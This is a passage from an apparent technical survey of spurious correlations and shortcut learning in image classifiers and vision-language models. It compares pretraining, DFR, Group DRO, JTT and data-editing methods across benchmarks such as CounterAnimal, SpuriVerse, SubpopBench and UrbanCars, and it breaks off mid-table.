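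*From What to How* (2025) likewise finds CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and larger versions of CLIP more robust than smaller ones. But the captions cause other errors. The paper identifies more than 220 failures, including confusion over words with two meanings (such as "crane", a bird or a machine) and over writing in the image. CLIP did much worse than the linear classifiers in these cases.

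### Extrapolation failures and dataset bias

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, explain why fine-tuning a pretrained network helps much more in some cases than in others. They distinguish two kinds of shift that can make a model fail on new data. In an out-of-support shift, the new data contains something absent from the training data, such as night photographs after training on day photographs, and the model fails to extrapolate. In an in-support shift, the new data contains only familiar combinations in different proportions, such as more cats outdoors, and the model fails because the training data was biased. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with dataset bias.

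The logistic regression classifier from the discussion of last-layer retraining illustrates why. It gives an example the score 2.2c + 2.9s, where c is the core feature and s the spurious one. All four combinations of c and s occur in the training data, and the loss has a single minimum, so gradient descent reaches these weights from any starting point. A pretrained model that began with all its weight on c would still end up following s whenever the two conflict.

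Suppose we add a third input, n, which is 0 in daylight and 1 at night, and every training photograph shows daylight. The gradient for the weight on n is proportional to n, so it is zero throughout training, and the weight keeps its starting value. If that value is −6, a night photograph with c = s = +1 gets a score of 2.2 + 2.9 − 6 = −0.9, and the model misclassifies it. If pretraining has made the network insensitive to lighting, the weight starts at 0, the score is 5.1, and the model classifies the photograph correctly.

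Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove the general version for logistic regression. When the loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate ends at

w = w* + P w₀

where the training data alone determines w*, w₀ is the vector of starting weights, and P keeps only the part of w₀ that is perpendicular to every training input. Pretraining acts through w₀, so it can affect only predictions on inputs that point in directions missing from the training data.

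The same formula gives a more hopeful result under complete correlation. Suppose c and s are always equal in training, and both match the label in 95% of examples. Training then fixes only the sum of their weights, at ln 19, or 2.94, and the difference between the weights keeps its initial value. If both weights start at zero, each ends at 1.47, and an input with c = +1 and s = −1 gets a score of 0. If pretraining starts the weights at 2 for c and 0 for s, they end at 2.47 and 0.47, and the model follows c when the two disagree. If the starting weights are swapped, it follows s. Images that break a complete correlation are new combinations, so pretraining can determine whether the model classifies them correctly.

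A deep network's training loss has many minima that fit all the training examples, so its starting weights could matter even for an in-support shift. The theorem therefore only suggests what to expect from deep networks, and the experiments have to confirm it.

### How far the rule holds in experiments

Among networks trained from scratch, accuracy on shifted data usually rises with accuracy on ordinary test data, often almost along a straight line. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure effective robustness, which is how far a pretrained model's accuracy on shifted data is above that line. Pretraining may have improved both accuracies even if effective robustness is zero.

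Two pretrained vision transformers were fine-tuned on each of four altered versions of ImageNet. Two versions had in-support shifts. In one, half of the training images had a color tint specific to their class and the rest had random tints, while all test images had random tints. In the other, common and rare classes swapped frequencies between training and test. Effective robustness was close to zero on both, but substantial on the two out-of-support shifts, where the test images were upside down or had tints absent from training. Changing the strength of the bias usually made no difference.

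The exception was a tint that matched the class in 90% of the training images instead of 50%, where the pretrained networks were somewhat more robust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that random tints were then so rare that the shift was nearly out-of-support, and that pretraining helped the network learn more from the few it saw. They cite earlier work by Tu and colleagues, in which pretrained language models also generalized better from a small number of counterexamples. This may also explain why the ConvNeXt did well on Waterbirds with only 240 minority images. Learning more from a few counterexamples may be the most important benefit of pretraining for natural datasets, where counterexamples are often rare but seldom missing.

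Results on natural shifts mostly fit the rule. None of 55 pretrained models, the largest with a billion parameters, had an effective robustness above 1.8 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that closely resembles ImageNet. On sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, the gains were large, but mainly for pictures that looked unlike anything in ImageNet. This comparison is limited by how few pictures were in-support, meaning that they looked like ordinary ImageNet photographs: only 162 of about 51,000 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions.

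Pretraining can also create a weakness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a result by Salman and colleagues in which a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them.

### Reweighting a pretrained model, or giving it better data

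If pretraining and methods against dataset bias correct different errors, combining them should work better than using either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, where the training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017. A model has to do well both on later years and in underrepresented regions. They fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet50 and refitted its last layer with a version of DFR that weights the groups equally.

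Pretraining and DFR each improved effective robustness in the worst region, and combining them improved it most, so a large pretrained model still benefited from DFR. The two methods corrected largely different test images, and the combined model got most of both sets right.

The result was less clear on altered CIFAR-10 images, which had a class-specific tint in training and black borders at test time. Instead of using DFR, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the correlation between tint and class from the training data. Combining pretraining with this balanced data gave the highest accuracy on shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness. The sets of images that the two remedies corrected also overlapped more, presumably because every test image posed both problems.

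Pretraining also makes it practical to replace a large biased dataset with a very small unbiased one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took photographs of women from CelebA and used an image-editing model to change blond hair to brown or black, or the reverse. They kept only the changes inside the hair region. They put each original and its edited copy into the new dataset with opposite labels, so hairstyle and all features outside the hair, such as age and background, were equally common in both classes.

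They then fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer on 64 of these images. The model had high accuracy and high effective robustness, while the same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. The model also did well on men, though the set contained none, and pretraining can provide this kind of extrapolation. Networks trained from scratch on edited images also became more robust, but their accuracy stayed substantially lower even with many more examples.

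This is a strong case for pretraining, though not for pretraining alone, because whoever edits the images must know that hair is the core feature and be able to change it without changing anything else. They don't need to list the spurious features or label any groups. A balanced set of unedited photographs of blond and non-blond women also worked, but less well.

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min et al., 2024) proposes a method for making CLIP robust across groups without group labels. It argues that models like CLIP may still depend on spurious features, and that tuning them in full takes a lot of computation and leaves them highly specialized.

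There is less evidence about diversification at large scale. Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to language models with up to 1 billion parameters and clearly beat simpler baselines on one of two tasks. Benoit and colleagues found that the choice of pretrained network could change the accuracy of disagreement methods by 10 to 20 points. Both results suggest that pretraining and diversification work together, but neither shows how much diversification would add to the largest current models.

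### Shortcuts that come from the pretraining data

Zero-shot classification avoids the bias of a fine-tuning dataset, but it inherits the correlations in the pretraining data. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP had never trained on the Waterbirds dataset, so this sensitivity to backgrounds must have come from its pretraining.

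The largest test of this kind is CounterAnimal, which Wang, Lin and colleagues presented in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist and labeled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they compared the background on which one CLIP model did best (the easy group) with the one on which it did worst (the hard group). That model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. The final dataset has 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

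The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of other models that classified each image into one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. B, L and bigG are vision transformer (ViT) sizes, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion filtered pairs | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
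| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Training ViT-L/14 on five times as much LAION data reduced its drop in accuracy from easy to hard backgrounds by less than 2 points. Carefully filtered data and larger networks helped far more. Two ViT-B/16 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other a CLIP model trained on filtered data, both reached 85.0% on easy backgrounds, but the ImageNet network was 4.4 points more accurate on hard ones.

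This doesn't mean ImageNet training is safer in general, because Wang and colleagues chose the hard photographs by the failures of a CLIP model, which favors networks that make different mistakes. They did this deliberately because earlier tests, built around the failures of ImageNet models, had made CLIP look unusually robust. CounterAnimal shows that CLIP models share shortcuts of their own, and that the ranking of two kinds of model can depend on which model's errors were used to build the test.

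Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. They prove that, in a simplified version of CLIP's training, the model will match the background with the caption if the two are strongly correlated and the background takes up enough of the image. To check this, they fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine classes of object, each usually shown against its own background color. CLIP's own training method was no more robust than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background color as well as the object.

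Later work questions how much of the CounterAnimal drop is due to backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with OCCAM, a method that focuses the classification on the object. If the background were the only problem, the gap between the two sets of photographs should have shrunk. It stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on 5 billion filtered pairs. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. For example, a polar bear on grass may be farther from the camera than one on snow. The paper tests 18 versions of CLIP on a new dataset that varies such factors systematically.

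The drops in the table therefore probably overstate how much the models rely on the background, especially for the strongest ones. But differences in viewpoint or distance between the two sets of photographs can hardly explain the Waterbirds result, because Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto their backgrounds.

### Vision-language models that answer questions

Vision-language models newer than CLIP combine an image encoder with a language model and can answer questions about a picture. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, with 20 possible answers per photograph. On easy backgrounds, MiniGPT-4 had an accuracy of 48.0% and LLaVA-1.5 had 40.1%, both much lower than the CLIP models. On hard backgrounds, their accuracy fell by 8.3 and 10.0 points respectively, less than for most CLIP models.

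In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on a wider range of shortcuts. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then flagged some of these errors as likely to come from a spurious feature, and people checked its selections. For example, a model might answer that the weather is rainy because the image shows an umbrella, even though the sun is visible.

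For each of the 194 errors that passed this check, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept an error only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present, which left 124 shortcuts. The table gives percent accuracy on the original images, on the generated images with the feature, and on questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks.

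| Model | Original images | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o's score on the original images is low by design, because that set contains only questions it had answered wrongly. The other models' scores are more informative. All of them did worse than random guessing on the original images, so models from different companies share many of the same shortcuts. The generated images are easier, but the best model still scored only about 11 points above chance on them.

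These figures describe how models fail when a shortcut is present, not how often that happens. The 124 confirmed cases make up about 1% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.2% of all questions. The true share is probably higher, since the selection was strict and began with GPT-4o's own judgment of its errors. All of these models now have successors, which may do considerably better.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference for most models. Telling them to name possible spurious features before answering raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original images and from 42.9% to 58.1% on the generated ones, but lowered it by about 2 points on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-VL 7B did best on the original images with this prompt, reaching 51.6%. Since even that is only about 11 points above random guessing, Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting is unlikely to solve the problem.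 Still, GPT-4o's gain shows that it could often recognize the right evidence but had not relied on it, as DFR also shows for image classifiers.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models and tested them on kinds of shortcut not in the fine-tuning data. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

| Fine-tuning data | Original images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 |
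| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original images with shortcuts | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with shortcuts | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 |

In one model, training on generated images more than doubled accuracy on unfamiliar shortcuts but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. In the other, Llama 3.2 11B, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on the original images but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to attend to the whole scene, and that models normally depend on shortcuts for part of their accuracy.

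A less favorable explanation is that the model may simply learn to discount conspicuous cues, since the most conspicuous cue in every generated image points to a wrong answer. This would help with new shortcuts but hurt on ordinary questions, where such cues are usually right. JTT can have a similar effect when it upweights errors so heavily that the model associates the background with the wrong class. Adding ordinary questions recovered about half of the lost accuracy for Qwen but also reduced the gain.

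### When more data changes the feature a network uses

Supporters of pretraining often expect scale itself to solve the problem. A theory of simplicity bias from 2026 makes this expectation precise and says when it should fail. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a trained network as a way of compressing the training labels. Someone who wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible can first send a prediction rule and then the corrections it needs. For N training examples, the cost that depends on the rule p is

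L(p) + N · D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label, compared with the best possible predictions. The theory assumes that a network learns whichever rule has the lowest total. With little data, L dominates and a simple rule wins. As N grows, accuracy counts for more. The core rule becomes cheaper than the spurious one when N exceeds

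[L(core) − L(spurious)] / [D(spurious) − D(core)]

Suppose the core rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and predicts every label, while a rule based on color takes 200 bits. The number of examples at which a network should switch to the core rule depends on how often the color rule predicts the label correctly.

| Color matches the label in | Extra bits per label | Examples needed to switch |
|---|---|---|
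| 90% of examples | 0.469 | about 3,800 |
| 99% of examples | 0.081 | about 22,300 |
| 100% of examples | 0 | No number is enough |

When color is completely correlated with the training labels, a rule based on color needs no corrections, so more data of the same kind never justifies the longer rule. The theory predicts no switch to the complex feature here, or in any other case where that feature predicts the training labels no better than the simple one.

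Marty and colleagues cannot read L directly from a network, so they estimate it from how fast a network learns. They take a dataset in which only one feature is informative, train networks on larger and larger parts of it, and measure each network's loss on the next part. Their estimate of L is the total loss above the final level. By this measure, a feature is simple if networks need few examples to learn it, whereas Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting linear pieces.

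Experiments tested the theory on handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. In one set of experiments, the digit's color was an easy but unreliable clue. Networks relied on color when trained on small datasets and switched to the digit's shape when trained on larger ones. Making color less reliable caused the switch at a smaller dataset size, as predicted. Across all the configurations tested, the correlation between the predicted and actual switching points was 0.976. The actual switches were gradual, though, because a network can use both features at once, while the theory compares rules that use only one.

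A different experiment shows that more data can also do harm. Each image of a digit carried a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but a network had to memorize many patterns to use them. Networks relied on shape when the dataset was of intermediate size, but switched to the watermarks as it grew. With a larger bank of patterns, the switch took more data. If a hospital's images contain many subtle traces of the scanner or the ward, collecting more images could make a model less robust at other hospitals.

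Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces L for complex rules, because the network has already learned much of what those rules require. In the example with 90% correlation, reducing L for the core rule from 2,000 bits to 500 would make the network switch to that rule after 640 examples instead of about 3,800. This fits the finding that pretrained networks learn more from rare counterexamples. However, Marty and colleagues used randomly initialized networks in their experiments, so they did not test the effect of pretraining.

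Complete correlation would remain a problem unless pretraining made the core rule shorter to describe than the spurious one. If a color rule takes 200 bits, the core rule would have to take fewer. That may happen when the core feature was a labeled class in pretraining, as many birds are in ImageNet-22k. But a network that has seen billions of web photographs has also learned to recognize water, grass and snow, which makes rules based on the background shorter too.

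## How the methods compare in robustness gained and information required

The reported gains come from experiments with different networks, data splits and amounts of tuning. For example, ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% in one study and 79.7% in another. A method that reached 80% would gain 39 points over the first figure and almost nothing over the second. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that researchers often work on the same problem under different names and rarely compare their methods with relevant alternatives. A few studies, however, have run many methods under one protocol.

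### SubpopBench: twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, built the SubpopBench benchmark from 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each of 20 methods, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, chose the best on validation data and reran it with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models in all.

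Besides spurious correlations, they study three other problems, and a dataset can have several of them at once:

- In attribute imbalance, some values of an attribute, such as the background, are rare in training.
- In class imbalance, some labels are rare.
- In attribute generalization, the test data contains attribute values that never occur in training.

Yang and colleagues ran each method with group labels for the training and validation sets, for the validation set only, and for neither. Without group labels in training, methods that use groups treat each class as a group, so Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst class. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent when neither set has group labels. The CheXpert task is to detect whether a chest X-ray shows any disease.

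| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert | Mean of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| LfF | 75.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 | 42.2 | 13.7 | 52.9 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Group DRO, on classes | 73.1 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 61.5 | 74.7 | 64.5 |
| DFR, on classes | 89.0 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 66.2 |

As expected, JTT and LfF lose their advantage here because they need group labels for tuning. JTT does no better than ERM on average, and LfF does worse.

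Much of the other two methods' gain comes from balancing the classes. CheXpert alone accounts for about 60% of Group DRO's average improvement, and resampling the classes to equal size gave a mean of 64.3%, almost the same as Group DRO's. DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds looks like an exception. DFR usually refits the last layer on the validation set. If it did so here, that set's even split of backgrounds would explain the score.

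Yang and colleagues also balanced the data separately for the last layer and for the rest of the network. Balancing the last layer's data helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance but not with attribute imbalance, where better features helped more. No combination beat ERM on attribute generalization. The claim that ERM's features are good enough may therefore hold for spurious correlations but fail for other kinds of shift.

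Group labels for the training data greatly improved Group DRO but did not help ERM or JTT, which don't use them. When Yang and colleagues also removed the group labels from the validation data, scores fell by less than 2 points on average, as long as they selected models by worst-class accuracy.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Average validation accuracy is a poor guide because it gives small groups so little weight. Suppose two models have the following accuracies on a hair-color task like CelebA:

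| Group | Share of validation images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 85% | 98% | 94% |
| Blond women | 14% | 80% | 92% |
| Blond men | 1% | 40% | 80% |
| All images | 100% | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Model A has higher average accuracy, although model B is twice as accurate on blond men. Model B has higher worst-class accuracy, a measure that needs only the ordinary labels. Blond people are the worst class for both models, and model A classifies 77.3% of them correctly, compared with 91.2% for model B.

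Yang and colleagues tested such rules by using each one to decide when to stop training, then comparing the model's worst-group test accuracy with that at the best stopping point. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. MIMICNotes contains clinical notes, MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs.

| Selection rule | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMICNotes | MIMIC-CXR | MetaShift | Mean |
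|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 19.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Yang and colleagues list class imbalance as a problem in the first four datasets but not in MIMIC-CXR or MetaShift. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy instead of average accuracy gains 10 to 31 points on the first four, 4 points on MIMIC-CXR and less than half a point on MetaShift. The rule therefore seems to work mainly when the worst group belongs to a rare class.

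Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy can fail when the classes are balanced. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of the images in each class. Model A classifies 99% of the matching images and 40% of the rest correctly, so its accuracy is 96.1% in each class. Model B classifies 95% and 85% correctly, so its accuracy is 94.5% in each class. Worst-class accuracy therefore equals average accuracy, and selecting by either one picks Model A, which is less robust.

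ACE's held-out loss and the groups that Garg and colleagues infer also allow model selection without group labels, but only if the method has already separated the relevant features.

Worst-group accuracy is also incomplete, because it doesn't measure precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 30 of them and raises 10 false alarms, while another finds 45 and raises 95. If the groups are ill and healthy patients, the second model has the higher worst-group accuracy, 90% compared with 60%. But only 32% of its positive predictions are correct, compared with 75% for the first. In the models Yang and colleagues trained, the lowest precision in any class tended to fall as worst-group accuracy rose.

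### Gains that disappear with equal tuning

Fair tuning had already reduced the apparent gains in a related field, domain generalization, in which models train on data from several known sources, or domains, and are tested on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets in a test suite called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every algorithm and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

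Carefully tuned ERM matched the state of the art on all the datasets. It averaged 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, compared with best published results of 84.5% and 65.5%. Part of this lead comes from a larger network, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a ResNet50 and most earlier work on PACS used a ResNet18. This difference doesn't affect the comparison among the nine algorithms, because they all shared the same setup.

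DomainBed provides less evidence about strong spurious correlations. In six of its datasets, the domain mostly changes how the images look, for example from photographs to sketches. The domain changes how the images relate to the labels only in Colored MNIST. ERM's success on DomainBed is therefore compatible with Group DRO's gains on Waterbirds.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its hyperparameters. They accept choosing them on test data only if researchers disclose this and limit how often they consult that data. By this standard, many results for gradient penalties and disagreement are upper limits on the robustness gained.

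### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests what happens when data is scarce. Most of its datasets have 1,000 images and a spurious feature that matches the label in 98% of the images in at least one class. Each minority group then has 8 training images and 2 validation images. The networks started from random weights. One scored 99% on its validation set but only 9.2% on its worst test group.

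Across nine versions of five datasets, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 26 points and DFR by 14. The gains ranged from −3 to 49 points for Group DRO and from −2 to 38 for DFR. Both methods were at a disadvantage, since Group DRO started from an already biased network and DFR usually had only 32 images, all of which the network had seen in training.

Two validation images per group are also too few to choose a model. Suppose one network classifies 80% of a minority group correctly and another 40%. Choosing by accuracy on two images from that group, with a coin flip for ties, would pick the worse network about 21% of the time. Group labels were also hard to obtain automatically. The study clustered heat maps of what the network had relied on, but the clusters were too poor to use for four of the nine dataset versions.

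The most consistent method in that study edits the training images. A generative model alters each image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. The method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 41 points, and it can work under complete correlation because it creates the missing combinations. However, the study used a network trained on unbiased data as the teacher, in place of an expert who would have to judge about 4,000 images per dataset.

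*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares methods on larger datasets. Every method uses the same pretrained ResNet50 and optimizer, and the network from the last pass through the data is the one kept. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. UrbanCars has two spurious features. Spawrious, whose spurious feature is location, has an easier and a harder version.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Spawrious, easier | Spawrious, harder | Mean |
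|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1 | 44.8 | 20.0 | 55.1 | 34.1 | 45.6 |
| JTT | 80.6 | 49.8 | 71.2 | 53.7 | 26.6 | 56.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 87.6 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 40.2 | 74.9 |
| DFR | 92.2 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 | 77.0 |

JTT, Group DRO and DFR all had access to group labels. DFR and Group DRO are close on average, but each is clearly better on some datasets. JTT's 49.8% on CelebA is far below the 81.1% in its original paper.

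Alavi's own method replaces the background or another suspected feature in every training image. With exact edits it reached 94.0% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, better than DFR, but the edits came from the same tools that produced the datasets. With edits from a general image generator, the figures fell to 80.0% and 72.0%, because only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background's true category. Replication by others would be useful because the paper has a single author, who discloses that AI assistants drafted the proofs and helped run the experiments.

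All these tests assume that minority examples look the same in training and afterward. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that leading methods fail badly when the minority group itself changes, even if the only difference is how the data is split into training and test sets. The paper proposes its own method for this case, which was an incentive to look for settings where other methods fail.

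### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one prominent spurious feature, or shortcut, but real images usually have more. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study two at a time. Each image shows a car in the center, and the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's type in 95% of the training images. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The training set has 8,000 images, according to the paper's 2023 supplement, so neither matches in 20 of them.

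The table shows accuracy in percent, calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report. The first column weights each group by its share of the training set.

| Method | Average | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
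| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Subsampling, object labels | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| DFR, background labels | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| JTT, first model trained for 1 pass | 95.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 55.8 |
| JTT, first model trained for 2 passes | 94.6 | 71.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3 | 82.3 | 93.7 | 61.2 |

When Group DRO had labels for only one shortcut, the network relied less on that one and more on the other. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. The effect was most extreme with subsampling by object, where accuracy fell by 49 points on images with a misleading background and hardly changed on images where both shortcuts mislead.

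Which shortcut JTT addresses depends on when its first model stops training, and no single stopping time captures both. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. An early error set therefore mostly contains images with the wrong background, while a later one also includes images with the wrong object.

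Adding a third feature to the earlier logistic regression example explains the effect. The core feature had a weight of 2.2, and the spurious feature, here the background, had a weight of 2.9. A watermark that indicates the correct class in 80% of training examples, independently of the other two features, gets a weight of 1.4. The table gives the score for the correct class when the core feature indicates that class. A negative score means a wrong answer.

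| Shortcut removed | Only background wrong | Only watermark wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 3.7 | −2.1 |
| Watermark | −0.7 | 5.1 | −0.7 |
| Background | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The watermark helps the core feature outweigh a misleading background, so removing it makes the model fail on a group it used to get right. Yet the lowest score in the table's rows rises whichever shortcut is removed. Alavi proves both results for linear classifiers whose features are independent given the label. The model gets every group right once the core feature's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts, so it is best to remove the strongest shortcut first.

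Experiments on photographs agree with the theory. Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds, then edited the images to randomize the watermark, the background, or both. Randomizing only one shortcut was clearly worthwhile in this experiment. Randomizing the watermark raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%, although accuracy on images where only the background was misleading fell modestly, from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy reached 93.4% when the background was randomized instead, and 98.2% when both were.

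Adding shortcuts also leaves fewer images in which all of them are wrong. In another of Alavi's tests, pictures of cats and dogs had four artificial shortcuts, each matching the label in 95% of images. All four would be wrong in about 6 images per million, so the training set of 8,000 probably had none. Worst-group accuracy was 0.2% for JTT, 34.4% for Group DRO and 43.6% for DFR, compared with about 71% when images were edited to randomize all four shortcuts.

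Methods that use group labels for one known shortcut, whether for Group DRO, subsampling or DFR, are the most vulnerable to other shortcuts. Labeling every shortcut helps, but subsampling UrbanCars by both shortcuts left only about 80 of the 8,000 images, and average accuracy dropped to 71.1%. Methods that upweight errors are also vulnerable, because one set of errors reflects only what the first model relied on when the errors were collected. Suppression has a similar weakness, since a model that can't use one simple feature may just switch to the next.

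Training several models to use different features is in principle the best approach for handling multiple shortcuts, as the results on collages with four predictive blocks suggest. But Li and colleagues' comparison did not include the gradient penalty, D-BAT or DivDis, and having more features means having to choose among more models.

Li and colleagues' method also trains several classifiers. It alters the training images in one way for each known shortcut, such as swapping backgrounds, and fits a separate last layer to each kind of altered image. Another classifier detects which kind of change a test image shows and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method's accuracy was 90.8% when both shortcuts pointed to the wrong class and 96.7% on average. It needs no group labels, but someone must know what the shortcuts are and how to alter them.

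"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" also reports an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar one to every test image lowered a ResNet50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Changing the textures of the training images, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture, slightly increased reliance on the watermark. The evidence for such side effects is weaker here than on UrbanCars. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on the carton class by 36 points with the changed textures and by 30 without them, a difference of only three of the class's 50 validation images.

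How shortcuts interact in transformers is less clear. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that adding a weak shortcut to a strong one may make a model rely less on the strong one, but leaves the question open.

### The families side by side

Reviews differ on how much supervision some methods need. Garg and colleagues put DFR in the same tier as JTT because both use group labels only for validation data. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) counts DFR among methods that use partial group annotations. The second description is more informative because DFR also trains on the validation group labels.

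The gains in the table come from different protocols, so they are not comparable between rows. They are gains in worst-group accuracy unless marked as average accuracy.

| Family | Needed for training | Needed for selection | Works under complete correlation? | Gain over ERM, in points | Cost in average accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
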